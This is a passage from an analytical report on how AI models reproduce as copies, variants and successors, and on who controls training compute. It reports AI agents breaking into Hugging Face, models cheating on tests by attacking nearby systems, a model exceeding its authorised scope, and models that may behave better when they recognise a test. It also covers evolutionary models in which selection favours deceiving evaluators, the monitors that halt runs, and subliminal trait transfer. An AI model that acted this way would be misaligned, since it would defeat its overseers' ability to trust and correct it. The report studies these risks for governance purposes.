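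Descent is still the better criterion for both boundary cases. Whether training began from an existing file or from random numbers is a fact that at least the developer can always establish. Any compute threshold is arbitrary, since a third is no more natural a cutoff than a half. Epoch AI also follows descent when it counts models over 10²⁵ FLOP, listing Llama 3.1-405B once and leaving out its many fine-tunes.

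But whether a model is a successor or a variant is a poor guide to how much hardware it took to make. A modest company could train the small distilled network, which is a successor, for a few hundred thousand dollars. Training the example model on another 36 trillion tokens would only produce a variant, yet it would occupy the original 2,100 chips for another 90 days.

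## Who authorizes a successor?

The company that trains a successor authorizes it. The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York require developers of the largest models to notify officials, publish safety plans or report accidents, but none requires a licence before training begins. The company's managers first approve the training run, then use of the model by employees, then its release, and they can refuse at any stage.

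### Permission inside a company

Before a company can train a successor, someone has to decide to take chips away from customers or other research. Companies publish little about how they make that choice and much more about their safety reviews.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. At the High level, a model needs safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of capability that OpenAI tracks this way: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards but can't stop a training run by itself. OpenAI's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board provides oversight.

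This system gives managers little basis for refusing to start a successor. Before training, a model's weights are random and it has no capabilities to measure, so managers would have to forecast from smaller models. The system is better suited to interrupting development.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) recommends a stricter procedure, in which a developer prepares structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is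 harder to predict than an aircraft's or a reactor's.

Several senior managers would review the document, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report, lists a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Giving each reviewer a veto is an improvement on a group that can only recommend, but all the reviewers work for OpenAI.

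The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. That leaves a large gap, because pre-training produces the successor's weights before reinforcement learning starts.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the later stages. A model starts in sealed-off research environments, then moves to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and then to outside customers. It has to pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI says the advisory group and the board committee "may" be involved in these decisions, which leaves it unclear when their involvement is required.

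Other companies have similar bodies. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, several internal councils at Google DeepMind could review a response plan, and Anthropic would escalate high-risk cases to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to represent the company's public mission.

Early safety policies also included promises to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting both development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic had pledged to pause training in such a case, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead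 over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this change is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival, but it also weakens the promise most when competitors are close.

### What an AI system may start by itself

For now, OpenAI and Anthropic both reject letting a model build its successor without people. Lehane (2026) writes for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can do so safely. Anthropic's Amodei calls it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

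That still leaves room for smaller training runs. Agents already launch experiments for researchers, and a person who gives them a compute budget doesn't have to approve each one. With 1% of the example model's pre-training compute, agents could train about ten 1-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. These would be new models, trained from random weights, though much weaker than the one that launched them.

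Software has a clearer role in stopping a run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that page the safety, security and research teams after a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The September guidelines recommend that a run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that by November OpenAI had built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research workload's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

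This monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. For the example model's 160 billion tokens of reinforcement-learning attempts, that would be about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.03% of pre-training compute. The delay while engineers rebuild their systems is likely to cost a company much more than this compute.

Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model help with AI research, but only if the model advances the frontier, and safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, and compares it to a control rod in a reactor. If each model had to help build the next and training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Older models could keep working during the wait, so the rule would slow the cycle of models building their successors without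 stopping research.

### The halted runs of 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer, while it used smaller runs to test whether models behaved as intended and the new safeguards worked.

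OpenAI raised a separate concern on August 7, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before. The framework classes a model as Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can, given a general goal, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems. OpenAI told reporters that its tighter rules were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

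The company restarted the large run on August 28, after putting its new requirements in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra as Critical and announced that OpenAI would release the model anyway. This was consistent with the framework, which allows the release of a dangerous model if safeguards reduce the risk enough.

OpenAI's evidence came largely from its own tests. It recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack and gave models very hard tasks with a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the older model, and separate filters were meant to catch some of the rest. However, a model may behave better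 when it recognizes a test, and OpenAI advises developers in its own September guidelines to track whether this is happening.

Anthropic also stopped some training that summer. In a post on August 31, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. (An environment here is a set of tasks and tools on which a model practises.)

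These pauses probably delayed fine-tuned variants more than newly trained successors. OpenAI's large training run was for "future versions of Astra", so it probably started from existing weights. The 11-day halt in September was broader.

At the end of September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back. The company had authorized the model's training but then refused to authorize its release. Shelving a model doesn't delete its weights, so its developer can still correct it with more training or build on it.

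In November, by contrast, Anthropic withheld permission to start training a successor. Amodei announced that the company was moving the pre-training of its next model from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the new weights from theft. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that no specific incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. This is the clearest case of a company postponing a successor among the halts of 2026.

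UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research continues during the slowdown and will make up part of the lost time. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees will follow. It now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters.

Amodei argues that a six-week delay is substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the example model's developer left its 2,100 chips idle for six weeks, it would waste about $6.4 million, nearly half the price of pre-training. In practice it would find other work for the chips, so the main harm would be falling behind rivals. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified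 tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

The companies themselves decided on all these pauses and when their own conditions for resuming had been met. Even the White House learned of the Astra delay because OpenAI "voluntarily informed" it, an official told Axios.

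### What the law requires

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the notice can be due before training has finished. The developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. It also has the duties described earlier for anyone who substantially modifies such a model. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, but a company could still train it.

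California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to TensorFeed. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the threshold applies to heavily trained variants as well as successors. Its strictest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally. The law applies to a company once it starts training such a model, but doesn't require it to get approval first.

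New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, although WXXI News reported that developers had to register from November 2026. The state learns from registration which companies are building frontier models, but it doesn't decide whether a particular training run can go ahead.

| Law | Training compute | Multiple of the example model | Cost at $3 per H100-hour | In effect |
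|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.5 | $21 million | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | 15 | $210 million | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | 15 | $210 million | January 1, 2027 |

The example model falls below all three thresholds. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B would exceed only the European threshold, while Claude Opus 4, Grok 3 and Grok 4 would exceed all three.

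OpenAI has also supported Illinois's SB 315, and Lehane hopes the states will converge on common safeguards for Congress to adopt. However, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that American states and foreign governments still disagree on key definitions and on which models to cover.

Legal duties are strongest once a model is in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with the California and EU rules. It applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might evade oversight. The Preparedness Framework goes beyond what the law requires, which means much of what OpenAI promises about halting a run is company policy that it can rewrite.

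This didn't change when President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29, 2026. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary.

### Should anyone else have to agree?

The companies have one obvious advantage over a regulator because they see the evidence first. An outside agency would struggle to judge which research workloads could safely resume after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, and it might delay harmless work while missing the dangerous part.

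Critics of outside approval also distrust the people who would grant it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator a single point of failure and objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, mocks the idea as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

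Le Pogam also complains that only companies with large legal teams could comply, so the leading laboratories would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Axios expected the same accusation in June, when Anthropic published its proposals for federal law (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). There is a real danger that the largest companies will shape the rules, but whether the rules would affect small companies depends on the threshold. A startup that can't spend $210 million on chips for a single model will not reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic's proposal would start at 10²⁵ FLOP, but only for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026).

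The first argument for outside approval is that outsiders lack reliable ways to check leading developers' safety and security claims (Brundage et al., 2026). OpenAI, for example, wrote the standard it used to justify releasing Astra, ran most of the tests and judged the result. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) calls that summer's incidents a "warning shot".

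Competition is an even stronger reason, and the companies cite it themselves. OpenAI complains that it has to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asks for mandatory federal ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that commercial incentives can turn AI development into a race to the bottom. Anthropic's abandoned pledge shows how that can happen even at a company that worries about it.

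Companies' expertise is a good reason to let them make the first judgement, but not necessarily the final one. Evaluators with permanent, employee-level access could see much of the same evidence. In September, Anthropic committed to providing such access and Altman promised to match it, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). The evaluators could then advise an agency with the power to refuse authorization.

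Amodei's own position has moved in that direction. In June, Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or delay deployment. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also wanted a law to block training when a model reaches certain capabilities without matching safety improvements. He would also require a risk assessment before each new training run. These rules would come close to requiring a licence for the most dangerous models, though not for every successor.

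In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and thinks the company draws others into the race by taking part in it. The governments that would have to act seem to want less restraint. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September Trump rejected a slowdown and China's Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A national licence would leave foreign developers free to continue, which is probably the most serious objection to it.

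Altman and Brockman made a different proposal a few hours after Amodei's November essay, calling for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

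As a basis for the limits they suggest perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If p is always one eighth, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. A developer can measure perplexity throughout pre-training, so in principle it could stop training a successor partway through, long before anyone could test the model as an agent.

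A model's perplexity depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published values for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

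## What does each form pass on, and can selection act on it?

Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection are variation, heredity and differential fitness. How far each form of AI reproduction meets them depends mostly on the weights. Running copies share the same weights, fine-tuned variants alter them, and newly trained successors don't inherit them.

### Competition between models

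Running copies of one model differ only in their conversations and any saved notes. An operator could load the most successful copies' notes into all the others, and after many rounds the notes might be very good. But selection would be acting on the notes, and deleting them would undo the improvement in every copy.

Selection has more variation to act on when copies of different models compete for chips. Suppose an operator has room for 1,000 running copies and starts with 200 of model A and 800 of model B. Each round, demand for A grows by 50% and demand for B stays the same. The operator divides the chips in proportion to demand.

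| Round | Demand for A | Demand for B | Copies of A | Copies of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 800 | 200 | 800 |
| 1 | 300 | 800 | 273 | 727 |
| 2 | 450 | 800 | 360 | 640 |
| 3 | 675 | 800 | 458 | 542 |

Model B loses about a third of its copies even though demand for it never falls. Nobody has changed a weight in either model. If this continues, model A ends up with nearly all the chips, leaving no variation for selection to act on until someone supplies a new model.

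### Five ways to make a child

In November 2026, Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, released *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a preprint on whether language models could reproduce and evolve by themselves. It compares five ways they might do so. The first column of the table below also gives the nearest term used in this report.

| Mode | What the child inherits | Source of variation | Cost of one copy | Outcome |
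|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights file (exact copy) | All the weights | None | A file copy | Replicates but can't evolve |
| Retrain from a "genome" each generation (successor) | A short program | Errors in writing out the program | Training a small model | Evolves, but whatever selection ignores drifts |
| Treat the weights as the genome (variant) | The weights | Random changes to them | A file copy | Dies out, freezes, or improves a little and stalls |
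| Teach the child (successor) | The program and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the program | Billions of tokens and days of chip time | Program copied almost exactly, knowledge only in part |
| Copy and fine-tune (variant) | The weights and a training text | Changes to the text | One fine-tuning run | Not tested |

In the second mode, a tiny language model memorizes a Python program, which is its genome, and writes it out when given the prompt "Let there be life!" A sealed-off environment runs the program, which trains a new model from random weights to write out the same text. The environment samples each character randomly, so the text sometimes contains errors, which are the mutations.

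The simplest genome was 1,791 bytes long and trained a network of about 1.2 million parameters. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring were exact copies. Every mutation in the others was fatal, because nearly any change to working code breaks it. Hintze then gave the program comments, which the computer copies but never runs. A harmless mutation in one comment passed to all 20 of the mutant's children, and to all 20 offspring of one of those children, so the variation was heritable.

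To test whether selection could improve such a lineage, he started with a deliberately poor copier, which reproduced itself exactly only 5.5% of the time. Each of the 100 models had the same compute budget for training itself and producing offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the improvement: one made the network wider and the other increased its learning speed.

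An earlier run shows that the outcome depends heavily on the selection criterion. In that run, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to reproduce. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 places in one generation. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population was extinct by the next generation.

Traits that didn't affect success decayed. One lineage carried 100 general-knowledge questions with their answers, and 26 of those lines mutated over 300 steps. Another carried the controller for a simple game in which an agent must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. This lineage was selected only on its score and had a perfect controller after 107 steps. By then, a mutation in its training code had roughly doubled the cost of each copy, and the mutation persisted because cost no longer affected selection.

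In these experiments, the child inherits from its parent a recipe for making a model, but no weights. A commercial successor can inherit its predecessors' training code in much the same way. The experiments are a fair demonstration that selection can work without inherited weights. But the models were very small, and most had learned little beyond their own recipe, so the experiments don't show how well a recipe would pass on a large model's abilities.

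### Random changes to the weights

Copying a file takes far less computation than training, so Hintze also tried a lineage that reproduces by copying its weights. The weights express a program that copies them, changes a few at random and saves the result as the child. The program also contains a controller for the block-catching game, and models with better controllers had more children.

The network had 10,761 weights. At the highest of four mutation rates, each weight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, so a child differed from its parent in about one weight on average. At the lowest rate, about 97% of children would be identical to their parent. Hintze ran 100 populations at each rate for up to 5,000 generations.

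The ancestor handled 50% of the blocks correctly. Surviving models averaged only 57% to 60%, and none came close to perfect. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because mutations that broke the copying program accumulated faster than selection could remove them.

In 12 of the populations at that rate, mutation stopped. In all 12, nearly every working model wrote the characters "#0" into the line of code that alters the weights, which turned the rest of the line into a comment. The program still copied the weights but no longer changed them. Such a lineage spreads because none of its children carries a fatal mutation. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero to prevent this, all 80 further populations died out.

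He concludes that evolution in self-copying models may limit itself, since a language model, unlike an organism, can reduce its mutation rate to zero. That seems right for lineages in which the models' own output controls the copying. It applies much less to the variants people make now, because people supply the changes, usually to get something the parent model can't do.

Those changes aren't random, either. Fine-tuning shifts the weights towards better answers, and even Sakana's evolutionary search varied only its merging recipe, not individual weights. Hintze's result is evidence against blind mutation of weights as a route to better models. He didn't test the mode closest to current practice, which is to copy the weights and fine-tune them on a text that the lineage also passes on and varies.

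### Resemblance in model families

Variants always inherit something from their parents, because fine-tuning and merging both start from the parents' weights. But this doesn't settle how closely the variants keep resembling their parents.

In their census of Hugging Face, Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance by treating each model's descriptive tags, such as its task, languages and licence, as its DNA. They compared models by their shared terms, giving rare terms more weight. Related models were much more alike than random pairs, and the likeness usually faded with each generation between them.

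Surprisingly, two children of the same parent on Hugging Face resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite. Suppose a model has 100 traits and each child changes ten of them at random. A child then shares 90 traits with its parent but only about 81 with a sibling, because the sibling has changed too. If every child instead changes the same ten traits in the same way, siblings share all 100 with each other but still only 90 with the parent. The Hugging Face families are evidently closer to this second case.

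The changes run in consistent directions. The listed task differed in 23% of parent–child pairs, and about 95% of those changes fit a single ordering of tasks, in which general language tasks tend to come before classification and reinforcement learning. Children usually have fewer listed languages than their parents, with the change mostly towards English, and their documentation is about half as long as their parents'.

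These findings describe the models' labels, not their weights. If a popular fine-tuning tool fills in the same tags for every user, siblings will have similar labels even if they behave differently. Still, one would expect this pattern when thousands of people adapt the same base model for similar purposes.

Reproductive success is also extremely uneven. Laufer and colleagues counted almost 120 million pairs of siblings among 191,072 links from parent to fine-tuned child, so the average child has about 1,250 siblings. A few base models must account for a large share of the children. That gives selection plenty to act on, though people may choose a model for its famous name or convenient licence as much as for anything in its weights. Because most family lines end after a generation or two, inherited changes rarely have long to accumulate.

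### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Distillation can pass on a trait that no reader could find in the training text. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on small open models, in four steps:

1. They instructed a teacher model to love cats, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
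2. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a student, made from the same base model as the teacher, on 10,000 of these outputs. The student never saw the instruction about cats.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

The student often answered that it was the cat. One hypothesis, from Zur and colleagues, is that the probabilities of unrelated tokens are entangled, so making "cat" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. A student that learns to produce those numbers would become more likely to say "cat". Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they left out of the training the tokens at points in the lists where teacher and student would predict different tokens.

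Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile and depends on the rank of the LoRA adapter, which limits how complex a change fine-tuning can make. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at ranks well above or below the best one and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

Whether the student shows the teacher's preference also depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Before training, the student named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it did so in 50.4% when the prompt introducing it as Qwen was present in both training and testing. When that prompt was left out of the test, the figure was 12.9%. In another run, a student trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT named the wolf 97.9% of the time under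 the same prompt and 0.9% of the time under the Qwen prompt.

The effect may matter in practice even if it is an artifact, because many people fine-tune with LoRA and leave the default prompt in place. It also appeared reliably in OpenAI models that Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned through the company's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA is responsible there. If a developer chose a teacher for its skill at maths, an unrelated quirk could spread through its students without helping any of them, which biologists call hitchhiking.

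The student in these experiments started from the same base weights as the teacher, so the results are not evidence that lists of numbers would pass a quirk to a successor trained from random weights.

### Teaching a network from scratch

In Hintze's last experiment, the child did start from random weights. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, one of the smallest real language models, with 0.6 billion parameters. It was too small to compose a genome (the smallest model that managed to had 27 billion parameters), so Hintze first fine-tuned it to write one out. The genome contained a program that made the parent generate text, and another that trained the child, a new network of the same design, to match the parent's probabilities for every next token. The child was also trained to write out the genome.

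The child copied the genome very well. From about 1 billion tokens of training onwards, most of its offspring genomes worked and many were exact. Knowledge passed on much less well. Hintze measured it on seven standard tests as

recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

A child that only guesses has a recovery of 0, and one that equals its parent has a recovery of 1. At 2 billion tokens, the child's recovery was about a third. On a four-choice test, where guessing scores 25%, the child of a parent that scores 70% would then score about 40%.

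The child kept more of the facts its parent was most confident about, and matched its parent most closely on the kind of text the parent generates without a prompt. The best-fitting curve would level off at a recovery of about 0.41, but a straight line fits the results equally well, so we can't tell whether more training would close the gap. Qwen3 was trained on 18,000 times as much text as the child. Hintze did not measure any later generation, but he expects each one to lose more, as happens when models train repeatedly on other models' output.

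Producing this child took about two days on a rented H200 or three on a consumer graphics card. Producing a population of 100 better ones, each trained on 10 billion tokens, would take about four and a half years on one consumer card.

A company that distils a model can also add text written by people, use several teachers and train for much longer, so the result for one small model is closer to a minimum for what successors can inherit. Selection also requires differences between parents to show up as differences between their children, which the experiment couldn't test because it had only one parent.

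### People allocate the compute, models design the successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, looks further ahead, to AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computation each design gets. Kenneth Harris is a neuroscientist at University College London. His model, published in April, has three ingredients:

- **y(t)** lists how much there is of each program in generation t.
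- **f** is a program's fitness, the computation people grant to its descendants. F is a grid with these values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- **Q** contains the probabilities that each program will design each possible successor. It depends on how the programs work, and people don't control it.

Each generation follows from the one before:

y(t+1) = QF y(t)

F first multiplies the amount of each program by its fitness, and Q then divides the result among that program's successors. If a program with 100 units has a fitness of 2 and designs one successor 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, those successors start with 140 and 60 units.

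The statistician Ronald Fisher showed in 1930 that average fitness rises from generation to generation when offspring are identical to their parents. The rise in each generation equals the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. For models A and B above, the average growth factor starts at 1.10 and the variance is 0.04, so the next average is 1.10 + 0.04/1.10, or about 1.14.

This guarantee disappears once programs redesign themselves. If every program designs a slightly worse successor, average fitness can fall towards zero, and people can only choose among the designs that exist. A program's long-run success therefore depends on its whole line of descendants. Suppose people double the computation for model K, but all its later descendants have a fitness of 0.5, while model L and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5.

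| Generation | K's line | L's line | K's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 200 | 150 | 57% |
| 2 | 100 | 225 | 31% |
| 3 | 50 | 338 | 13% |

K looks like the better choice after one generation but has almost lost by the third. Harris calls the long-run geometric mean of a line's growth factor its lineage exponent, which here is 0.5 for K and 1.5 for L.

He can prove that fitness rises to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and the programs meet a condition called η-locking. This condition means that every program has a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and from then on only copies itself. Suppose η is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 2. At least a tenth of the unlocked programs' offspring are then locked copies, so the number of unlocked programs can grow at most 1.8-fold per generation. A locked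 line with a fitness of 1.9 will eventually outgrow them, and one with a fitness of 1.95 will outgrow both.

But the line that grows 1.9-fold per generation needs about 43 generations to gain tenfold on a group that grows 1.8-fold. Locked copies eventually take over the whole population, so this process ends in exact copying, as it did in Hintze's 12 frozen populations. A weaker condition requires only that every program have at least a probability η of producing a successor no worse than itself. This sets a minimum for long-run growth but lets fitness keep rising and falling.

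Developers already store old weights, which is a little like locking. But a retired model normally gets no computation, while the theorem requires locked copies to keep multiplying.

Harris acknowledges that the model is extremely simplified. It leaves out communication and strategy among AI systems, coalitions, and any response by AI systems and people to each other's behaviour. Programs can't adjust their designs to the competition. Each program has exactly one parent, because the model doesn't allow merging or the reuse of parts from several earlier systems. This leaves out the hardest problem with real successors, which is that they may draw on text and code from a dozen models.

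Today's models also don't set Q by themselves, since people at Anthropic supervise even the share of AI research that Claude leads. There are also few successors. Epoch AI's count of the largest models included only a few dozen, and in a population that small, one company's change of plan could matter more than any long-run tendency.

### When deception adds to fitness

Harris uses the model to ask what happens if people can't tell real ability from the appearance of it. He splits fitness into two parts:

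f = f_C + f_D

Here f_C is the computation a program gets through capability, and f_D is the computation it gets by misleading its evaluators. If a program can get at most 10 units through capability and 3 through deception, only a program that gets the maximum from both has a fitness of 13. With η-locking, average fitness must approach 13, so capability and deception both approach their maximum.

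This can happen without any program intending to deceive, because any trait that makes evaluators overrate a program counts as deception. The result follows rather directly from the assumptions that deception increases fitness, that capability and deception evolve independently, and that their contributions add up. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough and cut off their computation, f_D would be highest for honest programs and selection would favour honesty. In practice, then, the outcome depends on how often evaluators are fooled. Harris suggests allocating computation by performance on objective tasks instead of human judgement. He concedes that programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer reward misleading people in particular.

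Automated tests can also favour deception if they measure the wrong thing. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) gives each simulated model a set of beliefs. Every belief has a true value, which can be good or harmful, and a signal, which is how good it looks on an alignment test. A harmful belief that looks good counts as deceptive. Models with better signals have more offspring, and true value has no direct effect on selection.

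With a correlation of ρ between value and signal, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

That is 25% if the test is unrelated to true value, about 10% at a correlation of 0.8, and zero for a perfect test. With the unrelated test, selection raised the share from 25% to about 35%.

Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters: good, nearly neutral, and harmful but good-looking. Even when only a tenth came from the harmful cluster, deceptive beliefs ended up as 32% of the total. The nearly neutral cluster also supplied some deceptive beliefs, so their share rose by less than a jump from 10% to 32%. When the three clusters were equal in size, the models did well on the test, but their average true value was about zero.

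These percentages depend on invented distributions, so only their direction means much. Selecting more strongly for high scores changed the final level of deception very little. Eicher found that deception fell significantly, without a loss of test performance, only when evaluators became better at recognizing true value, the tests changed over time, and mutation kept supplying new beliefs.

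## Which of the three forms does control of compute hold back?

In Harris's model, people influence evolving AI systems only through the computation they grant. That gives them control only if reproduction takes enough computation for somebody to notice it and refuse. For the example AI model, the three forms of reproduction take enormously different amounts of computation.

| | One copy running for a year | One fine-tune | One pre-training run |
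|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 9.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| H100-hours | About 175 | About 12 | 4.5 million |
| Price at $3 an hour | About $525 | Under $40 | $13.5 million |
| Who says yes | Software, within the operator's limits; with open weights, whoever has a chip | Whoever holds the weights, subject to any licence | Managers at the developer |
| How visible it is | A fiftieth of one chip's time, lost among other conversations | One rented chip for half a day | 2,100 chips for 90 days, drawing about 2.3 megawatts |

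The H100-hours assume 15% utilization for generating text and 40% for training.

### Capping the total and deciding each case

Whoever controls the chips has two quite different powers. They can cap how many chips an operator has, or decide whether a particular job may run on them.

A cap on compute lets the operator choose how to use the chips. With 1,000 H100s, the example model's developer could run about 50,000 copies at once, make about 1,900 fine-tuned variants a day, or repeat the original pre-training in a little over six months. A cap also restricts less as software improves. For instance, Kwon and colleagues introduced a better way to allocate memory, which let the same chips produce two to four times as much text.

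Deciding case by case works only if someone knows what each job is and there are few enough jobs to review. Epoch AI's list of published models above 10²⁵ FLOP had 33 entries, so a small office could have reviewed them all. In 2026 users added about 200 Qwen derivatives to Hugging Face every day, and reviewing those would take a much larger office. Running copies are far too numerous to review individually. If 4.4 million run at once, as the estimate for OpenAI implied, and each reply takes 40 seconds, 110,000 start every second.

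### Why chips are easier to control than files

The best-known case for controlling AI through its hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and one person's use of them leaves no less for anyone else. Chips are physical objects, with four properties that make a regulator's job easier:

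1. They are detectable, at least in bulk, because large-scale training and deployment often takes thousands of specialized chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
2. They are excludable. A seller can refuse to supply a chip, and an owner can refuse to let others use it.
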